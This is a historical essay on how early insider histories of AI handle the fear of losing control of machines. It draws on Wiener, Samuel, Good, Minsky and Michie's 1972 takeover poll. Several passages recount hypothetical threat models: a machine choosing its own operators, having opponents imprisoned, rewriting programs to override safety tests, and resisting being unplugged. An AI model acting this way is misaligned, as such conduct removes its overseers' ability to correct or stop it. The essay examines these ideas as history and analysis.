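# How histories of AI by its pioneers and early chroniclers treat the fear of machines beyond human control

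## The books, their authors and how to read them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. John McCarthy, then a young mathematician, coined the term for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. A history of the field for general readers appeared within about twenty years, and several others followed. The best known came from people who had worked in AI or knew its founders well. Many readers first learn the field's history from these books, which also record what the founders and their friends thought of the old fear that machines might surpass their builders or stop obeying them.

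An insider history is a history of AI by someone who worked in the field or by a chronicler. A chronicler is a writer who was never an AI researcher but had close personal access to people in the field, and who recorded it mainly through interviews.

### The main works

The oldest of the well-known histories is Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979). McCorduck, a novelist and English teacher, is the clearest case of a chronicler. In the 1960s she worked at Stanford as assistant to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. From 1971 her husband, Joseph Traub, chaired the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were professors. In 1983 she and Feigenbaum, one of the subjects of her history, published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's national computing project. For the 2004 anniversary edition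 of *Machines Who Think*, she wrote a 30,000-word afterword on the years since the original.

Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* came out in 1992, though later writers usually date it to 1993. According to a biography from the Brain Preservation Foundation, Crevier took a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974 and founded an imaging company, Coreco, in 1979. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly described him as an engineering professor at the University of Quebec and an AI entrepreneur. He knew the technology at first hand, but for much of the story he relied on interviews with the field's leaders, among them Newell, Simon and Marvin Minsky of MIT.

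Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) is a researcher's technical history. Nilsson joined a group working on learning machines at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961 and later became a professor at Stanford. In the preface he says that he has taken part in the quest for fifty years, nearly as long as the field has existed, and that he thought an "insider" should try to tell its story. He puts the ideas ahead of the personalities because he believes nobody can appreciate the history without some understanding of how the programs work. He also thanks the six federal agencies, three of them military, that funded research he took part in.

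McCorduck returned to the subject in a memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), forty years after her history and after the deaths of Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky. Simon's *Allen Newell* (1997), a shorter biographical memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, recounts the life of a fellow founder and a good part of Simon's own. Oral histories are close to memoirs. They are recorded and transcribed interviews that an archive keeps as historical sources. Nilsson is the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007).

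### What access buys and what it costs

McCorduck writes that she decided in July 1973, during a summer at Stanford, to write a history of AI in the words of the people who were making it. She proposed the idea to her husband, Traub, and then to Feigenbaum, who liked it and arranged a lunch with McCarthy. McCarthy told her that it was too soon, because the major ideas had not yet emerged, and suggested a mathematical topic instead. Then he talked to her for nearly four hours and agreed to cooperate. Newell, Simon and their colleague Raj Reddy also agreed, she writes, if only because a busy wife would not press Traub to leave Pittsburgh.

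No outsider could have had her access. She spent hours with people at the height of their careers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had by then withdrawn to his house outside Boston. They were explaining work in progress, and she later called their accounts "spontaneous, provisional". The tapes and transcripts survive in the archives at Carnegie Mellon, so other historians can compare what people told her with what she printed. Nilsson had a different kind of access. He could explain how a program worked because he had spent his life building such programs.

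McCorduck later wrote in her memoir that she gave the researchers "the benefit of the doubt" because she could not assess the scientific importance of their work and they were the most exciting minds she had ever met. The only adversaries she and they recognised at the time were the sceptics who said that it could never be done. "I failed to see what else lurked in the shadows," she adds. That admission matters more to a study of the fear of machines than a list of factual slips, because a historian who thinks of the opposition as people who deny that machines will ever think is less likely to look for people who expect thinking machines and dread them.

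These books also contain ordinary errors of memory, and a date or remark in them is often only as reliable as one person's recollection. In one minor example, the memoir dates the lunch with McCarthy to July 1973, shortly after he made an emergency landing in Alaska in his small plane, but the foreword to the 2004 edition dates the same landing to the early summer of 1974. The memoir quotes her journal, so 1973 is probably right.

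Nilsson closes his preface with a remark by Newell, which he dates to 1982. Newell predicted that real histories of AI would come one day, as objective as historians of science could make them, but "That time is certainly not yet." Nilsson adds, "Perhaps it is now." Newell's essay was published the following year, with slightly different wording, as *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). In it, he singles out *Machines Who Think* as one of the few works to go beyond the historical scraps in scientists' prefaces and citations, though he finds no "deliberate historiographic pretensions" in it. He also warns "Reader beware" about his own account, because he had been a participant in the events and, in some of them, a partisan.

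Nilsson's "perhaps" therefore understates the problem. Newell was waiting for historians of science, and Nilsson had been a participant for even longer than Newell had been when Newell wrote his warning. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* is far more thorough than Newell's essay, with source notes at the end of each chapter, but Nilsson still had a stake in the field. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, academic histories often begin as doctoral dissertations, after years of archival research, and concentrate on technologies, institutions or cultures instead of heroes. Academic historians have criticised *Machines Who Think* as internalist, meaning that it explains the field by the ideas and people inside it and leaves out funders, wars, firms and neighbouring disciplines.

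### A short chronology

The Dartmouth meeting of 1956 is the usual starting point. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had proposed a two-month study by ten men. Its premise, as reprinted in Dr. Dobb's, was that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw already had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in logic.

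Results fell short of expectations, and in the 1970s the British and American governments cut their support. In Britain the cuts followed a damning 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the United States even Shakey, the mobile robot that Nilsson's own institute had built, had funding problems.

Business revived the field around 1980, when companies and investors took an interest in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing an infection. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, and the American military responded with a large program. By the end of the decade the products had again fallen short of the promises, and funding and confidence declined. People in the field call such a period an AI winter.

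The most recent development is the rise of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple computing units on very large amounts of data. In her memoir, McCorduck measures the change by the error rate of programs that label images, which fell from 28 percent in 2010 to under 3 percent in 2016. People get about 5 percent wrong.

McCorduck published her history after the cuts and just before the boom, and Crevier wrote his in an AI winter. Nilsson's book appeared in 2010, the first year of those image-labelling figures. Of the works above, only the 2019 memoir is by a writer who had seen deep learning succeed. A writer who played down the danger of superhuman machines in 1979 or 1993 had recently watched the field miss its own targets, and may have thought there was plenty of time.

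### Three worries that readers run together

In these books, "the fear of AI" refers to at least three different things.

The fear of being surpassed is the fear that machines will become more intelligent than people, whatever they then do. By McCorduck's account, Ed Fredkin of MIT voiced it in the 1970s when he said that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets. Nilsson uses a related term, human-level AI, for machines able to do most of what people do with their intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that might follow once machines can design better machines.

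The fear of losing control is the worry that people might no longer be able to direct, correct or stop the machines they had built. In her memoir, McCorduck cites the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has this fear in mind when he calls learning to control AI the essential human task of the century.

A moral objection is a claim that machines should not do certain tasks, even if they could. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early conversation program, made this kind of objection to automated psychotherapy. He argued that people in distress should have a human to listen to them.

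The three do not depend on one another. A machine could be much cleverer than its owners and still obey them. A fairly stupid one can get out of control, as in the old stories of the golem, a clay servant that its maker could not always manage. Weizenbaum's objection applies fully to a machine that is obedient and good at its job.

A reply to one fear about machines may do nothing for another, or may make it worse. On a page of questions and answers about the 2004 edition, McCorduck responds to the suggestion that our machines will replace us. She mentions the possibility that machines smarter than us will "lift the burden of managing the planet off our shoulders", which she calls "a rather pleasant prospect". This might give some comfort to a person who worries about being surpassed, but it describes what a person who worries about losing control is afraid of.

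McCorduck's best-known pair of terms blurs the same distinction. She calls the attitude that welcomes thinking machines Hellenic, after the helpful golden attendants in Homer, and the attitude that condemns them as wicked or blasphemous Hebraic, after the commandment against graven images. (She later realised she had borrowed the names from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*.) She defines the Hebraic attitude as a moral objection, but her examples in the memoir are the golem, Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, all creations that went rogue. The religious label makes a practical worry about control easy to mistake for a taboo.

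### Four questions, and the view to be tested

Because the books differ so much in kind, it helps to read any of them with the same questions in mind:

1. Where in the book does the fear appear? A page on golems in an opening chapter about legend does different work from a page on consequences near the end.
2. In whose voice? The author may be speaking, or an interviewee, a hostile critic, or a character in a play.
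3. What exactly does that person fear? It may be any of the three worries above, or a mixture.
4. What reply does the author give? Some deny that such machines are possible or near. Others offer a remedy, or change the subject. McCorduck, on the page about the 2004 edition, granted that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible" and judged the chance worth taking.

This report uses McCorduck's and Crevier's books, along with the memoirs, to test the common view that insider histories leave the fear to myth and fiction, opening with stories of disobedient creatures and then moving on to the science, where nobody is afraid. The openings of two histories help explain this view. *Machines Who Think* begins with a survey of imaginary and mechanical beings from before the twentieth century. Nilsson's first chapter, "Dreams and Dreamers", covers golems, the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*,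 and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws to keep robots harmless. He then turns to the "usable clues" that could make such dreams real.

Newell's essay fits the pattern surprisingly well. He lists more than thirty intellectual issues that had divided the field or its forerunners, going back to 1640, and none of them concerns control. The closest is "Replacing versus helping humans", which he dates from 1960. He mentions the golem, Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robots in a paragraph on reason and emotion, where he uses them to date the idea of a machine without feelings. He remarks that the golem's striking trait was literal-mindedness, but he doesn't connect this to control. A servant who does exactly what you said, whatever you meant, is a standard example of lost control. However, Newell was collecting disputes that had polarised scientists, so a worry that his colleagues seldom argued about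 would not have qualified.

The tables of contents offer some evidence against the common view. McCorduck has a late chapter titled "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", and Nilsson has a section near the end on possible consequences of human-level AI. But headings alone do not show whose views the pages below them present, or on what subject. The common view would be wrong if the histories reported working scientists' fears of losing control of real machines, and answered those fears. It would be half right if the histories treated the fear as more than legend but presented it only as the opinion of critics, or only as a moral objection.

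Omissions are harder to interpret. If a book from 1979 mentions no researcher who worried about control, few researchers may have worried, or the author may have heard the worry and left it out. To find out which, we need to look at what the researchers themselves were writing and saying at the time.

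## Documents of the time: what researchers said about losing control, 1960 to 1973

By July 1973, when McCorduck decided to write her history, several prominent scientists had warned in print that people might lose control of real machines. Their warnings appeared in *Science*, *Nature*, a technical yearbook on computing, and two American magazines with millions of readers. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, had said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as the blogger lukeprog noted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI.

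### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959 he lectured on automation at a scientific meeting in Chicago, and *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from this belief, that a machine always stays subject to its makers, who can step in whenever they like.

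Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. It scored each legal move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and played the move with the highest score. To learn, it stopped playing from time to time and reviewed its past games to find weights that fitted the games it had won better than the games it had lost. It then played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, Wiener reported, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

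Wiener's argument about time is better than his example of a checkers program that beats its author, since the author can still switch the program off. People control things by feedback, seeing what is happening and correcting it. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may have the power to stop it and still not know that they should. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. He granted that people may eventually understand everything a machine does, but this helps little if they understand it only after the machine has finished. In his industrial example, a man programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

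Wiener also worried about the orders people would give machines. He thought it quite possible that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably leave no one alive. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. He wrote that when we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

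None of this requires a machine cleverer than people. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, and most of his examples involve fast, narrow machines. He feared losing control of machines but had little fear of being surpassed by them. He also drew a warning about more capable machines from the history of slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both in full.

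Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a short article that he called a refutation. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or lesser ones derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Even a machine that changed its own rules or designed a better machine, he argued, would do so only because somebody had told it how. Samuel agreed that people should give a machine the right purpose, but he treated this as an ordinary precaution, like setting a thermostat correctly before going to bed.

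This answers what Wiener wrote about originality and slavery, because if the machine wants nothing, it is not a slave that might rebel. It is a much weaker answer to the rest of his case, since Wiener's war machine has no will either and ruins the country by doing what its programmers told it to do. The thermostat is a reassuring comparison because its owner can state his whole wish as one number, and a mistake leaves him with only a cold morning. It is much harder to state in advance what a country wants from a war, and there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

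Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962) opened *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a journal of political and social science, with the claim that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Computers had by then done a great deal of good, as Samuel said, but they had done it in jobs such as payroll and filing, which was weak evidence against Wiener. Nobody had yet built the kind of learning machine that worried him most, let alone put one in charge of a war. Samuel also noted, with some justice, that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when he thought that the danger from machines lay in our own stupidities and not in any independent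 will. Wiener never moved very far from this view, since a machine that carries out a badly chosen order to the letter does harm through its owner's stupidity.

Wiener took up the argument again in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* He conceded that Samuel, who designed the checkers program, had in one sense built in all of its unexpected intelligence. But Samuel had not foreseen all its new habits, or he would have had no difficulty defeating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener also acknowledged that Samuel, by his own account, was no expert at the game to begin with, and that he could win again with a little more instruction and practice.

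At least one leading researcher came to agree with Wiener on this narrower question. Donald Michie, who directed the department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that Samuel's program had learned to play as well as a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. He added that this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

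Besides the golem, *God and Golem, Inc.* includes the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and cannot stop it, and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener argued that the magic in these tales is literal-minded, as Newell later noticed of the golem. He expected automation, and learning machines in particular, to be equally literal.

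Wiener used legends such as that of the golem to describe a fault he expected in actual machines, and he discussed it as an engineer. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically steered car without a handle to take over if it headed for a tree. He thought that failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were useful against dangers that engineers already understand. For example, a pump can be designed to empty itself when it breaks down instead of bursting. But nobody can design such a device for a danger that nobody has recognised, and Wiener did not expect the worst dangers to be obvious in advance.

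He also thought that some people would gladly give up control. He called them gadget worshippers, and suspected that one of their motives was to avoid personal responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that they could not fully understand and could therefore call objective. This is partly a moral objection, but it also explains how people might lose control in practice without any machine misbehaving, which is quite different from the rebellion that Samuel had denied.

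### Good and the machine that designs machines

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In a 1959 passage that lukeprog reprints, he wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design an even better one, and "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he published an essay titled *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

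Later writers usually quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long technical paper in the yearbook *Advances in Computers*. Most of the paper is about the brain and how a machine might represent meaning using artificial neural circuits. According to Good's note, which the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, the paper grew out of talks at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering society's meeting in January 1963. People working on AI could therefore have heard about the ultraintelligent machine well before the paper came out.

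The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
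5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but it doesn't specify how hard the next improvement is. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the gains could shrink and the process could level off. The argument makes an explosion plausible, but how fast or how far it would go depends on facts about design that nobody knew in 1965.

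In the proviso to the last step, which appears in the book extract on Bookmate, Good proposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it. That could work if the machine is already well disposed, but otherwise people have no reason to trust its advice. Somebody therefore has to make the first machine docile without its help, and the proviso does not explain how. On a more generous reading, modest docility at the start is enough, because the first machine can help people control its more powerful successors. This is a reasonable hope, but it still depends on getting the first machine right.

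The proviso is also easy to leave out, and without it only a promise about progress remains. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a page of extracts, prints the sentence about the last invention but stops just before the proviso. Good himself omitted it elsewhere in the paper, when he repeated the point and predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century.

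Good favoured building the machine. His opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", an opinion he later reversed. At the time, he believed that machines would surpass people and that people needed this to happen, and he saw control as a condition for success more than as a reason to stop.

By 1970 Good was paying the condition more attention. Some people had suggested that we could always switch off the power. Good answered, in a passage lukeprog quotes at length, that the machine could recommend its own operators. It might suggest paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could encourage ridicule of its opponents and, if necessary, have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of the machines, if they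 can, as they should with politicians. He called for an association to consider the matter and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards.

### Minsky in Playboy and Life

Wiener and Good were distinguished but worked on the edge of AI, so a historian of the field might reasonably have given them little room. Giving Marvin Minsky little room would be harder to justify, since he had helped propose the Dartmouth meeting and ran one of the leading laboratories.

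In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted Minsky as saying that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, or to suppose that people could always compete with them in wit and wisdom. Minsky left open whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to". He thought the presence of intellectually superior beings would completely change human activities and aspirations whether or not people kept control.

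This is a doubt, not a prediction of disaster, and Minsky put more weight on being surpassed than on losing control. Clarke called the last few words ominous and remarked that few if any studies of the social effects of computers had faced the problem. He thought the stupidity of existing computers gave people a false sense of security. Everyone had heard of the machine that threatened legal action over an unpaid bill for $0.00. Clarke also quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire". Good had pointed out that fire once helped people keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke answered that this time we might be the other animals. Clarke too quoted Good's line about the last invention without the proviso.

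Two years later *Life* sent the journalist Brad Darrach to the Stanford Research Institute to see the mobile robot Shakey, which he spelled "Shaky". His sensational article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described the robot finding a block on a platform, pushing a ramp into place, rolling up it and nudging the block off. It named three men who had headed the project over the previous two years, including Nilsson, who later wrote *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*.

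Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that have powers beyond calculation. Darrach wrote that when he checked this with other people in AI, many thought the timetable wishful and a common remark was "give us 15 years", but all agreed that such a machine would come.

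The article is best known for that forecast, but its account of the control problem is more careful than its headline suggests. Much of that account comes from Minsky and his colleagues at Project MAC, the MIT computing laboratory. They began by pointing out that industry, telephones, power grids and airlines already relied on computers, and that governments would probably hand over more and more of economic planning, military strategy and even diplomacy. Engineers could program a very powerful computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably also write one that overrode the test. Darrach added that the computer need not be malicious to do this. A computer that could design a better one would start a spiral, which Minsky feared could get out of control. The larger machines of 1970 were already difficult to monitor.

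Darrach asked why nobody would just unplug the machine. Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or its defence is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. His operators know what is happening, but their country depends on the machine too much for them to stop it. This adds a third reason to distrust the switch, after Wiener's that operators do not know when to use it and Good's that they owe their jobs to the machine. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert held that people must solve the control problem before they put computers in charge of systems on which society's survival depends. Otherwise, Minsky said, people might never get control back from the computers, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

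Not everyone in Darrach's article was worried. Many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, regarded talk of computer autonomy as hoopla. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, was untroubled for a stranger reason. He hoped that people and the ultimate machines would work together without conflict, but he told Darrach that if he had to choose, he would side with intelligent life, in whatever medium it arose.

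Minsky later maintained that *Life* had misquoted him, an objection best known in connection with the forecast of three to eight years. Darrach, who wrote the article, certainly made mistakes. He called Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, whereas Michie put Samuel's program at the level of a good county player. He also likened five groups of circuits in the robot to sensation, reason, language, memory and ego. He might well have made a quotation more dramatic too, so little should rest on the exact number of years.

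The remarks about control are better supported, because Clarke had quoted Minsky expressing a similar doubt two years earlier. The version in *Life* is more vivid, and Darrach may have added some of the color. Still, the line about pets resembles what Fredkin, also at MIT, told McCorduck a few years later, so it may have been a common remark there. Minsky and some of his colleagues probably did talk this way, at least to visitors, but it is harder to tell how much the idea troubled them. When Darrach asked whether circuits might replace the human brain, Minsky smiled and said, "And why not?"

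### Michie's poll and the meeting at Lake Como

The best evidence from the period of how widely researchers shared an opinion is a poll that Michie took in 1972 and reported in *Nature* in February 1973, since quotations from famous men show little about how many colleagues agreed with them. Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence to estimate how many years it would take to produce a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, and how long it would be before the research led to significant industrial products. He also asked what AI and the study of the brain might contribute to each other.

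Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who replied regarded the risk as "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". On another question, most thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Some of these optimists may also have seen a serious risk of takeover.

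The forecasts were far more cautious than Darrach's. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a project that studies predictions about AI, reports that almost all the respondents expected human-level systems to take at least twenty years, with answers divided roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer. This is hard to reconcile with Darrach's claim that fifteen years was a common estimate in the field. Darrach may have met an unusually hopeful group, or people may have spoken more freely to a journalist than they wrote on a form. A second article from the same project, *Michie and overoptimism*, similarly argues that early forecasts survive mainly as public statements, which tend to be more optimistic.

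Michie's poll cannot show what the whole field thought. Even if he had drawn his sixty-seven names at random and all of them had answered, a result of one half could be wrong by about twelve percentage points in either direction. He did not report how he chose them, or how many skipped the question about takeover. The question is also vague, because "ultimate" gives no date and "takeover" could mean a seizure of power or a slow handing over of decisions. None of the three reported answers clearly fits someone who thought the risk small but worth worrying about. Michie himself wrote that such forecasts had no objective basis yet, and that one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

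Even an imprecise poll is useful for a history of AI, though. This one shows that a leading researcher thought takeover was a sensible question to ask his colleagues, and that about thirty of them, if most replied, did not dismiss it. Even if those thirty were not representative of the field, a historian who wrote that people in AI never thought about takeover would be wrong, and the evidence was available in *Nature*.

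Also in 1973, Oscar Firschein and colleagues presented a paper on forecasting AI's impact on society at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's main international meeting. They surveyed researchers to predict future applications. Their paper also contains a table of opinions about human-level machines, which later compilers counted as a separate survey. AI Impacts concluded that the table apparently duplicates Michie's results, which the paper mentions. It therefore provides no independent check on his figures.

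Michie's questions came out of a meeting he organised at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Ten men took part, including McCarthy, and nearly all were from AI and computing. Michie gave each participant two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. The papers he circulated beforehand included Good's on the ultraintelligent machine. He and Good had been close friends since their code-breaking days at Bletchley Park. The group listed risks including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", a loss of freedom as people passed decisions to machines, and cut-throat international competition in AI.

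In his *Nature* article, Michie, who was running an AI laboratory, described how city dwellers might come to depend on computer systems that nobody could fully understand or control, even without superhuman intelligence. Cities would gradually join up the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and engineers would later add programs that could plan and take decisions. His suggested remedies were procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and teaching programs for the people who used such systems. The danger he described is close to the one Wiener feared, but it involves town services instead of nuclear weapons.

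The meeting led to little action. McCarthy said it was too early to speculate. Powell found that the participants all signed a conclusion in which they agreed that computing was beginning to have important social consequences, but recommended no action and held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

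## Machines Who Think (1979): a history built on interviews

McCorduck began work on her history in 1973, the year *Nature* printed Michie's poll on the risk of takeover. Her interviewees included Minsky, whom two magazines had already quoted on control. She had the chance to ask most of the founders of AI, while they were still in mid-career, what they expected from machines cleverer than themselves. How she used that chance depended partly on who she was and what sort of book she wanted to write.

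### A novelist among the scientists

McCorduck had a degree in English and had published two novels. In *Pamela McCorduck*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she recalled that her first idea was another novel, about the "weird people in AI" she knew. She then thought she could interview them and splice the answers together into an "instant book", but it took about six years.

McCorduck had trouble finding money for the book. The Office of Naval Research called the project interesting and promised to think about it, she writes in her memoir. The National Science Foundation objected that she was merely a writer, not a trained historian of science. The National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down at once, even though it had a program for projects that joined the sciences and the humanities. An anonymous donor at MIT finally paid for travel and transcription. She learned only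 after the book was published that the donor was Edward Fredkin, whose private foundation sponsored oddball projects. She was still repeating Fredkin's forecast about machines outgrowing people forty years later. Gratitude cannot explain how she treated him in the book, since she did not know he was her patron while writing it.

At MIT, McCorduck interviewed Fredkin, Minsky, Papert, Weizenbaum, Shannon and Joel Moses. She also interviewed McCarthy at Stanford, and Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh. She calls Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon the founding fathers.

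A story from McCorduck's first interview shows the limits of interviews as evidence. Feigenbaum told her that in January 1956 Simon had walked into a class at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and announced that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. McCorduck printed the story word for word. When she repeated it to Simon, he laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" The account therefore rests on one former student's memory of a sentence he had heard some eighteen years earlier, and Simon himself wasn't sure he had said it.

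Interviews are better evidence about hopes and fears than about past events. Feigenbaum could be wrong in the 1970s about what happened in 1956, but what a researcher told McCorduck in the 1970s about his expectations for future machines is direct evidence of what he was willing to tell a friendly writer then. Her interviews are as much a primary source on the period's views about machines surpassing people as Michie's poll is.

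McCorduck was friends with some of the founders she interviewed. Simon used to walk past her house in Pittsburgh after work, and she would lean out and offer him a sherry. They talked for an hour or two about Proust, music and painting, and not much about AI, she told the Lex Fridman Podcast. On Simon's advice, she also organised a monthly salon where eight people, including the Newells and the Simons, discussed one hard topic at a time. These friendships gave her better material than formal answers would have. But if a founder remarked that machines would one day out-think us, they also made her unlikely to keep asking what would happen to us then.

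McCorduck herself contributed the book's mythology. She planned the history to show that people in many ages and cultures had felt the urge to create intelligence outside the human head, and that a science called artificial intelligence was now making it real. She hoped her colleagues in the English department would find this irresistible. The scientists were less enthusiastic. When the book came out, Feigenbaum told her he thought all the front matter was "kind of baloney", and he took ten years to change his mind. When Lex Fridman asked on his podcast whether the founders had wanted to forge gods, McCorduck said she didn't think so. She said Newell and Simon wanted to simulate human thinking, and Minsky "just thought it was a really cool thing to do".

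McCorduck, an English graduate, included the legends to give a young science a pedigree, and the researchers would have been happy without them. This counts against one version of the common view, in which people in AI put their fears away by confining them to an opening chapter on legend.

### Where the fear sits in fourteen chapters

In the table of contents of the 1979 edition, McCorduck summarises each chapter in a few sentences. The main text runs to 356 pages in five parts.

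Chapter 1, "Brass for Brain", takes up 27 pages. Its title comes from the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin, who oversaw the building of a machine to calculate the tides and declared, "We shall substitute brass for brain!" McCorduck surveys attempts before the twentieth century to create artificial minds, "both literary and real", and argues that modern AI is the latest and most successful instance of a long Western tradition.

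If AI continues the work of the people who told stories about golems and homunculi (the miniature men that alchemists hoped to grow), then the parts where things go wrong are also early thoughts about the same project. A reader could fairly ask what modern builders intend to do about those dangers. Wiener had read the legends this way in 1964, as descriptions of a fault he expected in real machines. McCorduck treated the ambition in the stories as an ancestor of the science, but the warnings mainly as evidence of how people feel about it.

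The chapters on the science begin with how philosophers and psychologists defined the mind, then cover the early computers, the Dartmouth meeting, and programs of the 1970s. Two of the chapter summaries deal with subjects Wiener wrote about. In chapter 2, McCorduck credits cybernetics, the field he founded, with a new model of the mind based on information instead of energy. In chapter 7, "Fun and Games", she describes how computers learned to play chess and checkers, and explains why this made IBM "so nervous". Samuel had written his checkers program at IBM, and Wiener had used it as his main evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. A reader who knew of the 1960 dispute would expect to find it in this chapter, but the only worry the summary mentions is IBM's.

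Part III, "Resistance", spends 42 pages on the critics. In chapter 8, "Us and Them", McCorduck speculates about why AI seems to provoke people to extremes. She introduces Mortimer Taube, who wrote *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*, as the first extremist. Chapter 9 is about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and was "walloped" by a computer at chess.

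Both critics held that the researchers would fail. The part of the history that McCorduck gave to opposition is thus largely about people who saw nothing to fear, at least from machine intelligence. This fits her later admission that scoffers and sceptics were the only adversaries she recognised. In chapter 8 she also asked a psychological question, why the subject drives people to extremes. That is a reasonable question, but it assumes that they have gone too far, and no answer to it can show whether they are right. McCorduck was fairer than this suggests, because in chapter 9 she asked the same question about the scientists. She wrote that Dreyfus found only what he expected to find, and that researchers with the opposite commitment did the same.

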